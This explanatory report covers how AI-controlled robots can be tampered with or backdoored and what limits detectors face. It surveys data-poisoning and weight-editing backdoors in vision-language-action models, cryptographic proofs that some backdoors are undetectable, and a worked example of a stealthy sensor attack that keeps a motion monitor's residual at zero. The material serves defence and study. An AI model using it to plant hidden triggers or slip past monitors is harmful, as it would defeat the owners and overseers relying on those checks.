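# Detecting Tampered or Backdoored AI Robots: Methods, Evidence and Limits

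## How a robot can be corrupted and what detecting it means

An AI robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its movements with a trained model and carries them out with motors. Its behaviour depends on its chips, software and model, and on the updates it receives. Corruption is any unauthorised change to a robot's hardware, software, model or data that alters what it does or could do. Tampering is deliberately making such a change, at any point from chip design to daily use. A technician who loads the wrong firmware by mistake corrupts a robot without tampering with it.

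A backdoor is hidden behaviour or access that stays inactive until someone who knows its trigger activates it. The trigger can be an object in view, a phrase, a particular input or a sequence of events. Some authors call a backdoor in a model a trojan. A robot with a backdoor can pass every ordinary acceptance test, because the buyer does not know which trigger to try. Detecting a backdoor therefore requires more than observing that the robot does its job well.

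### Neural networks and robot control models

The hardest part of a robot to inspect is its neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces the output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

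Engineers don't write down the rules that a model learns in training. An inspector can search ordinary software for a line that unlocks a door when someone types a certain password, but a file of weights contains only billions of numbers that work in combination.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the vision-language-action (VLA) model as an increasingly dominant design for general-purpose robots. A VLA model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a model trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, most of them made while a person steered the robot remotely. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the VLA model as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The input oₜ consists of the robot's images, instruction and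 own state, such as joint angles, at time t. The output Aₜ is an "action chunk", a short run of future movements that the robot carries out before it queries the model again.

Most recent VLA models have between 3 and 7 billion weights. OpenVLA, which is freely available and has 7 billion, takes up 15 gigabytes of memory and produces about six outputs a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor. Small onboard computers ran only the lighter half of split systems. The weights that control a robot may therefore be in a server room or a cloud company's data centre, in which case someone who takes the robot apart will not find them.

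The term "control model" covers both VLA models and models that write code to control a robot. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, take the second approach. They plan a task, then write and run control code for a robot arm.

### One robot from chip design to daily use

A warehouse robot might have a wheeled base and an arm that picks boxes from shelves. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such machines into four layers: physical parts, system software, decision-making, and the cloud services and data that support them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, uses seven. The exact number matters little, but a finer division makes it easier to see who can reach which layer.

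| Layer | Its job in the warehouse robot | Who could alter it before delivery | Who could alter it in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, laser scanner and joint sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's position | Component maker, assembler | Repair technician, anyone left alone with the robot |
| Chips | Run the software and, in some robots, the model | Chip designer, supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, chip factory | Anyone who swaps a circuit board |
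| Firmware | Starts each device and drives its hardware | Device maker, assembler | Anyone able to issue an update or plug in a cable |
| Operating system and messaging software | Runs programs and carries commands between them | Robot maker, authors of open-source packages | Administrator, intruder on the network |
| Control model | Turns images and instructions into movements | Data supplier, publisher of the base model, training staff | Anyone who retrains it, intruder on the server that stores it |
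| Actuators | Motors, brakes and gripper move the robot | Motor maker, assembler | Repair technician |
| Cloud updates | Deliver new software and weights, collect data from the fleet | Cloud provider, robot maker's staff | The same people, and anyone who steals their credentials |

A robot can be corrupted before it is assembled, starting with its chips. A chip designer combines its own circuits with blocks from other firms and sends the finished layout to a factory. A change made at this stage lies beneath all the software, so software running on the altered chip can't reliably detect it. At assembly, dozens of devices arrive with firmware already installed, and the assembler usually knows less about that firmware than its supplier does.

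The control model has a supply chain of its own. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, sorts the ways of planting a backdoor in a model into three groups. In data poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response, and the network learns that pairing along with its proper task. An attacker with access to the model's weights can instead edit them directly. In one experiment described in the report, researchers did this to language models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Finally, an attacker can change the network's structure, but a buyer can discover this more easily by comparing it with the published design.

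An attacker can do all of this without breaking into the robot maker. Large public datasets are spread across many web domains, some of which lapse. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve altered files to every developer who still downloads from it. An attacker can also take a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name.

Once a robot is in use, it can be corrupted in new ways. Feng and colleagues describe one that bypasses the control model, in which an unauthenticated program joins the robot's internal messaging network and publishes a false speed command that drives the motors past their safe limit. In another, a poisoned recording in the training set puts a backdoor in the trained weights, and a particular scene activates it much later and somewhere else. Where the harm occurs is then a poor guide to where the tampering happened. Updates also make detection harder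 because each one can replace firmware, software or weights after an inspection.

### Faults, flaws and crafted inputs

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at full speed into an aisle where a person is standing. Dust on the laser scanner or a worn brake would explain it, and both are ordinary faults that involve no unauthorised change. Engineers have traditionally kept safety, which deals with random failures, apart from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. But Feng and colleagues point out that failures and attacks can look the same from outside. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection, for example, can produce the same false reading.

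The cause might instead be an outsider who sent the robot a command over a network connection that had no password. The missing password is an unintended security flaw, which makes corruption possible but is not itself corruption. A window cleaner, one of the three consumer robots in IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), accepted new firmware without checking any signature. Such a robot is vulnerable from the day it leaves the factory, but it becomes corrupted only when someone uses the flaw to change it.

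A third explanation is an adversarial example, a pattern computed to push an unaltered network into error, which could be on a sticker on a shelf. *AttackVLA* (2025) covers both adversarial examples and backdoors on the same simulated robot tasks. In some of the adversarial attacks, a printed patch in the camera's view disrupted an unaltered model and made the robot err, though not in any specific way. For the backdoors, the attacker first trained the model on poisoned data, after which the trigger made the robot perform a movement sequence the attacker had chosen. An attacker finds an adversarial pattern after training has finished, but inserts a backdoor during training or by editing the weights later.

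That difference in history is hard to establish from behaviour. Reese and colleagues report that a strong wrong response to a patch could indicate either a backdoor or an adversarial pattern, and that this ambiguity, along with plain bad training, caused problems throughout their programme. An inspector might try the suspect patch on a second model with a trustworthy history. If that model also goes wrong, the patch alone is probably enough to explain the accident. If it does not, a backdoor becomes more likely but is not certain, because an attacker can tune an adversarial pattern to a single model.

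A trigger can be something an inspector could not spot in the room. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of the robot's own arm. The attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the backdoor produced the intended behaviour, exceeded 90% on five VLA models.

### Two hard cases

A manufacturer might build a remote-support channel into every warehouse robot so that its engineers can log in and restart a stuck machine, but leave the channel out of the manual. Existing definitions of a backdoor are hard to apply to this case. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, complained that writers use the word casually and without a rigorous definition, and the proposed definitions use different criteria. *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices* (Thomas, 2018) requires that the system intentionally include a means of triggering functions that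 subvert its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, requires that three tests all be met, those of intent, consent and access.

The support channel plausibly meets both definitions. Engineers built it on purpose, the owner never agreed to it, and it gives outsiders control the owner does not expect. Whether it is also corruption depends on whose authorisation counts. The manufacturer authorised the channel, but the owner's authorisation is the better standard because the owner answers for what the robot does in the warehouse. By that standard, the robot differs from the one the owner agreed to buy.

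The manufacturer could turn the backdoor into an ordinary feature by documenting it in the manual and obtaining the owner's consent, without changing the robot. An inspector who finds the channel therefore needs the contract and the documentation to determine whether it is a backdoor. Even a documented channel would be a security flaw if it used the same password on every robot.

In the other hard case, nobody planted the flaw. Suppose that in all the training recordings, the aisles closed to people had a yellow mat and the human operators drove fast there. The model may learn to speed up when it sees the mat. Kadam and Parsa note a related problem in models trained on long histories of observations, which can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Anyone who discovers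 the robot's shortcut can make it speed up in a busy aisle by laying a yellow mat there, just as they could with a planted trigger.

This shortcut is not corruption, because nobody made an unauthorised change. The TrojAI evaluators came to prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" for such shortcuts because "trojan" implies intent. If the data supplier had placed the mats deliberately, the robot would have a backdoor, even though the recordings and the weights could be identical. Only provenance, the documented origin and history of the data and the model, could then distinguish the two cases.

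The owner should take the robot out of service whether the fault is accidental or deliberate. An accident then calls for better training data, while tampering casts doubt on everything else from the same supplier. The distinction also affects how researchers score detectors, because a test that counts only deliberate backdoors will record a false alarm when a detector flags an accidental shortcut, even though the shortcut is a real danger.

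### What a detector compares the robot with

Every detector needs a trusted reference, something to hold the robot up against. There are four kinds.

| Trusted reference | Corruption it could reveal | Corruption it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A known good copy | Any later change to the files or parts it covers, including a dormant backdoor | Anything already in the copy, and any part nobody measures |
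| A set of clean models | A backdoor that leaves unusual patterns in the weights or responses | Changes to chips, firmware, sensors or motors |
| A physical model of motion | False sensor readings and altered motor commands | Harmful movements that obey the laws of motion |
| A record of normal behaviour | Unusual routes, speeds or network connections | A backdoor that has not yet activated |

A known good copy allows the most precise comparison. An inspector computes a short fingerprint of the firmware or the weights, which changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compares it with the fingerprint of the original. The inspector does not need to know what an alteration would do. In another method, attestation, protected hardware in the device signs a statement of what software or data the device is running. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334*, a verifier compares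 such evidence with reference values from a provider. Every other check assumes that one small component, the root of trust, is trustworthy. No evidence exists about the root of trust itself, so someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it, which does little to reassure an owner who distrusts the manufacturer.

Often no exact copy exists, for example when a supplier has trained a model to order. An examiner can then compare the suspect model with a set of models for similar tasks that are believed to be clean. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models when such a reference set was available. Detection is also easier when the suspect model was built from a known public one, because the examiner can subtract the original weights and study only what changed.

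A physical model of motion uses the commands sent to a robot's motors to predict where the robot should be a moment later, without modelling the robot's internals. The residual is the difference between this prediction and the sensor measurement. A large residual means that something is wrong in the chain from command to movement to measurement, whichever layer caused it. But a backdoored control model could send the robot smoothly into the wrong aisle while the residual stayed near zero, because the robot would be moving as commanded.

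Comparing the robot's actions with a record of its normal behaviour could catch that drive, if the robot had never gone there before. It could also expose the secret support channel on the day someone used it. But new shelving or a new shift pattern makes an untampered robot's behaviour look unusual, and a backdoor that has not activated produces no unusual behaviour to detect.

Comparing a robot with any of the four references can reveal only changes made after the reference was taken and before the check. If a poisoned dataset shaped the control model in March and the manufacturer fingerprinted the finished weights in April, the robot will pass the fingerprint check every morning with the backdoor still in place. A set of supposedly clean models fails in the same way if they all descend from one poisoned base model. So does a model of motion calibrated on a robot with a doctored sensor,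 or a behaviour log that began after the intruder arrived. The check can also come too early. *RFC 9334* acknowledges that a device's state may change immediately after it has produced its evidence.

### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of corrupted cases that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags every robot has a perfect detection rate. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. Lowering the threshold catches more corrupted robots but also flags more clean ones.

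Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the ROC-AUC. They plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI began with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Its teams spent so much effort adjusting their stated probabilities that the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the cases are ranked. The drawback for a fleet owner is that ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, including many with false alarm rates too high for any warehouse.

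For a monitor that runs while the robot works, detection delay also matters. This is the time between when the corruption begins to affect the robot and when the alarm sounds. A robot moving at two metres per second travels six metres in three seconds, so an alarm that takes that long may be too late to protect someone in its path. For a dormant backdoor, the delay is measured from activation, even if the tampering happened years earlier. Inspecting the weights could in principle find the backdoor before it activates.

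Even a detector with good rates can produce mostly false alarms, because corrupted robots are presumably rare. In a fleet of 10,000 robots of which 10 are corrupted, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 corrupted robots and 99.9 of the 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than one in eleven of the owner's roughly 109 alarms would be true. If p is the share of the fleet that is corrupted, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

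Laboratory tests can hide this effect. About half of the 19,264 models the TrojAI evaluators built for their tests contained trojans. If half of the warehouse fleet were corrupted, the same detector would raise 4,800 alarms, of which 4,750 would be true. Its ROC-AUC would be the same as in the real fleet. In the real fleet, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for even half the alarms to be true.

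False alarms add up when checks are repeated. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean robots each day, an owner of 10,000 clean robots gets about 100 false alarms a day. If those errors fall at random, about a quarter of the clean robots will have been flagged at least once within a month.

A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 109 flagged robots, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 10 robots would still be flagged, 9 of them corrupted. A second detector that reacts to the same accidental shortcuts as the first would clear far fewer of the uncorrupted robots.

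## Mathematical limits on finding a backdoor in a model

A detector may miss a backdoor because the detector is weak or because the backdoor is undetectable. Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors can exist in some kinds of network, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most specialists believe. The proofs show limits on what an inspector could learn from a model, although none covers a VLA model.

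### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a slight change, say to the last digits of the amount requested, and sell that service to applicants. The bank's check would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

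The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two ways of producing a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Honest training produces only the classifier. The dishonest procedure also produces a secret key, which lets anyone who holds it slightly change any input so that the classifier puts it in a different category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest classifiers from the honest ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

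Suppose an examiner must decide whether a model has a backdoor, and the odds are even that it does. The examiner's advantage is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so 1 means perfect detection and 0 means guessing. If the backdoor is undetectable, every efficient examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger. An examiner could still flag 90% of the backdoored models, but would also flag about 90% of the clean ones.

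The strength of the guarantee depends on what the examiner is allowed to see. An examiner with black-box access can only feed in inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can read every weight.

### Examiners who can only try inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can put a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, whatever training method the honest version uses. The proof assumes only that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so an owner who doubts it should also doubt the signatures on the robot's updates. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

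Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so running more tests doesn't help. Someone who has collected several triggered inputs still can't make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

This limit applies to an owner whose robot gets its movements from a model on a cloud company's server, since that owner has only black-box access. An owner who could read the weights would have a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as easy to discover that way.

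### Examiners who can read every weight

The 2022 proofs for white-box access cover only two kinds of small network, both with a single layer between input and output that the trainer fills with random numbers. The first kind, random Fourier features, applies a cosine in that layer. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Quantum-resistant cryptography relies on the same problems. The second kind replaces negative numbers with zero, and its proof assumes that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard to solve.

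In the cosine networks, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an examiner who sees the weights, the data and the random numbers can't detect the tampering. Proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure therefore doesn't protect a customer from this backdoor unless it also covers where the random numbers came from.

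These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature-based one lacks. Anyone who captures one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine networks, an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key, though well hidden, gives its holder no real advantage. Engineers also normally train all of a network's initial random weights rather than leave a layer random, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that training.

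*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to small networks but relied on a much stronger assumption. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job at a comparable speed but its code is very hard to understand. Developers have an ordinary reason to want this, because it would protect trade secrets and private training data in the models they release. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, a developer who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The paper extended the idea to language models by also assuming a suitable way to hide messages in text.

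They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. The theorem also compares an obfuscated network that has a backdoor with an obfuscated network that doesn't, so it does not apply when a robot buyer insists on ordinary weights.

### Why a good detector would solve Sparse PCA

In May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the white-box guarantee to the kind of pre-trained image classifier that people download and use. The proof covers networks that end in fully connected layers, where every output of a layer depends on every input to it. It assumes that Sparse PCA is computationally hard. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.

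The Sparse PCA detection problem is to tell pure noise from noise with a hidden pattern. For example, there might be ten lists of 512 numbers each. Either all the numbers are independent random noise, or a hidden group of 22 positions also shares a common component, so the numbers at those positions tend to shift together. Someone who knew the 22 positions could check them directly. Otherwise, there are more than 10³⁸ possible groups, and specialists believe that no efficient method does much better than guessing if the common component is weak enough.

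In symbols, each list comes from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown direction with only k non-zero entries and θ is the strength of the common component. For t lists of d numbers, detection is assumed to be infeasible when k is at most about √d and θ is far smaller than k√(log d / t). The main support for this assumption is its link to the planted clique problem, the problem of spotting a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

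Choudhary and colleagues made the link to backdoors by adding a little random noise to some of a clean model's weights. They proved that if the original model makes its decisions by a clear enough margin, the noise almost never changes a decision, so the noisy model is as clean as the original. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a pattern along a hidden direction.

A good backdoor detector could be used to solve a Sparse PCA puzzle. Someone with a puzzle could scale its numbers, add them to the clean model's weights and run the detector on the result. That result is exactly a clean model with noise added if the numbers are pure noise, and exactly a backdoored model if they contain the hidden pattern. The detector's output therefore solves the puzzle, so a detector that did much better than guessing would contradict the assumption. Access to the original weights doesn't help, because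 the person with the puzzle has them too.

This guarantee is weaker than the one based on signatures. The advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give the rate, so it doesn't bound the advantage for a network of a given size. The proof would also no longer apply if somebody found a fast method for Sparse PCA.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce the noisy clean model. The theorem rules out an efficient detector that accepts clean models, including noisy ones, and rejects backdoored ones. It doesn't rule out a cruder policy of rejecting every model that shows signs of added noise. That policy would do buyers little harm if honest suppliers never add noise, but it would reject many good models if routine processing leaves similar traces.

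### Tests on nine pairs of model and dataset

Choudhary and colleagues also planted the backdoor in three networks, each trained separately on three sets of images: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They repeated each combination ten times and reported the averages.

| Images | Network | Accuracy of original | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
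|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
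| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time with every network. On traffic signs, the results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

They then ran three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger on 90 backdoored models and 90 noisy clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the backdoored models and 31 of the clean ones, FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. The mean advantage was 0.12. Chance alone could produce an advantage of that size, because each comparison involved only ten models of each kind. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show a mean advantage of about 0.16. UNICORN does look somewhat better than chance. Among the Vision Transformers trained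 on traffic signs, it flagged half of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

In some cases a plain accuracy test might have worked better than any of the three. Adding noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points, whereas the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN by 9.1 points. A buyer who knew that such a network normally scores 94% would have reason to question one that scored 85%. The Vision Transformers lost at most 1.4 points, which a buyer could easily overlook.

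The theorem doesn't cover the models in these tests because it requires θ to be far below k√(log d / t). That limit is about 17 for ResNet-18, and the experiments used values from roughly 9,200 to 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues point out that θ does not grow faster than k from one network to the next. This is compatible with a theorem about ever larger networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable in a network of fixed size. With a pattern this strong, an examiner who had the original weights could probably subtract them and find the hidden direction with ordinary PCA, which for ten lists of 512 numbers starts to work at a θ of around 7. The tests are good evidence that these three detectors fail, but much weaker evidence that every detector would.

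Eggen and colleagues built a backdoor without added noise by strengthening a direction that the network had already learned for separating two categories. They tested it on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models with CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. On average, the backdoored models put between 85% and 100% of triggered inputs in the attacker's category, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations. But the triggers often worked on the clean models as well. In one combination, the clean model put 96% of triggered inputs in the attacker's category, so the backdoor added almost nothing. In another, the backdoor raised the rate from zero to 89%.

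Undetectability here is a conjecture. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody has one. Eggen and colleagues also assume that the examiner has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

### Examiners with unlimited computing power

The white-box proofs described so far assume an examiner with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published one that holds however much computing power the examiner has. They showed that, for a certain class of deep networks, backdoored and clean models follow almost the same probability distribution, so no test can tell them apart much better than guessing.

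The margin is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m. Compressing a million numbers into a hundred would give a margin of about 1%. A simple, fast test achieves a margin of roughly this size, so a faint trace does remain, but no test can do much better. The paper's own demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. In that case √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. The paper leaves the exact margin for future work.

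Even an examiner with unlimited time couldn't detect the backdoor by searching for the key, because honest networks of this class also have pairs of distinct inputs with almost identical outputs. If lattice problems are hard, nobody can find such pairs efficiently in an honest network, but a dishonest trainer knows how to produce them in a backdoored one. An exhaustive search would find pairs in either network, so finding one does not show that the trainer was dishonest.

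The theorem applies under three conditions. The first layer must be random, compress its input and stay frozen during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Ordinary classifiers fail the second condition because they reduce their inputs to a few categories and discard most differences between them. A VLA model that reduces camera images to a short list of joint movements probably fails it for the same reason.

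The backdoor also differs in kind, because it lets the key's holder change an input by an unusually large amount while barely changing the output. That might defeat a system that checks whether two images match, but it would not let an attacker command a robot arm to swing.

### How far the theorems reach for a robot

Choudhary and colleagues note that their undetectability proof doesn't depend on what task the network performs, so the lack of a theorem about VLA models is not evidence that their backdoors are detectable. It is still an open question whether an attacker could find a trigger that works when the input includes language or several kinds of data at once.

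An owner with a trusted copy of the original weights is much better placed than the examiner in the proofs. Both the backdoored model and the noisy clean one differ from the original file, so a fingerprint comparison would show that either one had been changed. The theorem is a problem when the owner expects the file to differ, for example after the supplier retrains the model, or when the only copy comes from the suspect supplier.

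The definitions also concern an examiner who studies the model before anyone uses the backdoor. Once a trigger appears, the robot misbehaves, and a person or a monitor may notice. A recording of that moment could be valuable. With the cosine networks of 2022, the owner could demonstrate that the backdoor exists by using one captured trigger to activate it at will. A recording of the signature-based backdoor in use would show that this one input causes misbehavior, but it wouldn't help anyone construct another.

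In the proofs, the attacker controls the exact values that enter the neural network. An intruder on the robot's internal computer network might be able to do this, but someone who can only put an object in front of the camera has far less control, since lighting, angle and sensor noise all alter the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues say that an attacker could make the signature-based backdoor tolerate some disturbance, so these variations make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

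### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if nobody can find it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do this, each of which depends on certain conditions.

A customer could require the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran the training correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the customer supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This method suits only a customer who knows exactly what training to ask for and is just renting computers. A robot maker that relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

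An owner could also train the delivered model a little further on clean data to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. When Choudhary and colleagues trained backdoored networks further on a small clean sample, the results were mixed. After 20 passes through the data, the attack success rate had fallen from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but it stayed above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived, so an owner could easily mistake the recovery for a sign that the model was clean.

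The most developed proposal changes how the robot uses the model without changing the model itself. The owner makes several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. If a trigger is a small, precise change to the input, the noise obscures it and the averaged output barely changes. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any model, even one its trainer designed maliciously, against changes up to a chosen size. The number of extra runs does not grow with the size of the model.

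The proof that the averaged model stays accurate requires the correct answer to vary smoothly with the input, which is a hard condition for a robot to meet. Two nearly identical views of an obstacle may require passing it on the left or on the right, and the average of the two movements leads straight into it. The owner also needs an upper limit on how much a trigger can change the input. Adding more noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it, such as a yellow mat on the floor or an unusual starting position of the robot's arm, either of which changes the input far more than any noise a working robot could tolerate.

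Averaging also slows the robot's decisions. OpenVLA produces six outputs a second, so a decision averaged over ten runs would take more than a second and a half unless the owner paid for hardware to do the runs in parallel.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan extended the theory in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models: Backdoor Removal without Detection* (2025). Choudhary and colleagues recommend that defenders focus on removing backdoors without first detecting them. Their experiments did not test input averaging, and their triggers could change each pixel by up to 24 of its 255 brightness levels, so noise strong enough to blur the triggers might also reduce the classifiers' accuracy.

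## Mathematical limits on detecting attacks from a robot's motion

An owner who can't find a backdoor in the weights can still watch how the robot moves. Control theorists have worked out which attacks a monitor cannot detect if it compares the robot's motion with a physical model. Their results cover attackers who alter commands on the way to the motors or sensor readings on the way back, but not a backdoored control model that commands the harmful movement itself.

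### From a prediction to an alarm

At each time step, the monitor takes its estimate of the robot's state, adds the expected effect of the latest command and predicts the next sensor reading. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard linear model:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here k is the step number, xₖ is the state (a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds), uₖ is the list of commands and yₖ is the list of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, B how commands change it, and C how the readings depend on it. The term wₖ represents random disturbances, such as a slipping wheel, and vₖ represents sensor noise. An attacker can add uᵃₖ to the commands and yᵃₖ to the readings.

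The residual is zₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ, where x̂ₖ is the predicted state. After each reading, a standard method called a Kalman filter corrects this prediction by a fraction of the residual. With one sensor, the monitor squares the residual, divides it by its normal variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, it instead computes zₖᵀΣ⁻¹zₖ, where the matrix Σ describes how the residuals normally vary together.

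Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) point out in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* that every threshold produces some false alarms, because the noise in this model has no upper limit. For one sensor, setting the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations of the residual gives a 1% false alarm rate. At ten readings a second, this produces a false alarm about every ten seconds, so a working robot would need a stricter rule.

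### A joint that drifts unseen

In an example with a single joint and no noise, each command adds to the angle. Then A = B = C = 1, and the model reduces to xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and yₖ = xₖ. The controller's target angle is zero. An attacker adds 0.1 radian to the command at each of ten steps and subtracts the accumulated drift from the reported angle.

| Step | True angle | Attacker's correction | Reported angle | Predicted angle | Residual |
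|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint ends up 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, from the controller's estimate of its position. If the arm extends 0.8 metres from the joint, its gripper swings through an arc of 0.8 metres. A lower threshold would not help, because the residual is zero throughout.

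Now suppose a wall camera connected to a separate computer also measures the angle, with a standard error of 0.05 radian. The owner sets an alarm to sound when the camera's measurement and the reported angle differ by more than 0.15 radian. The gap widens by 0.1 radian per step, so the alarm has about an 87% chance of sounding by the second step and will almost certainly sound by the third. The camera doesn't help if the attacker can alter its images too, or if the arm is out of view.

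### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

The same attack works on any linear system. The attacker simulates the effect of the added commands uᵃₖ, using xᵃₖ₊₁ = Axᵃₖ + Buᵃₖ and starting from zero, then adds yᵃₖ = −Cxᵃₖ to the sensor readings to cancel that effect. Griffioen and colleagues note that the readings then have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation, even with noise. The attacker needs to know A, B and C and must be able to alter every reading that the extra motion would affect.

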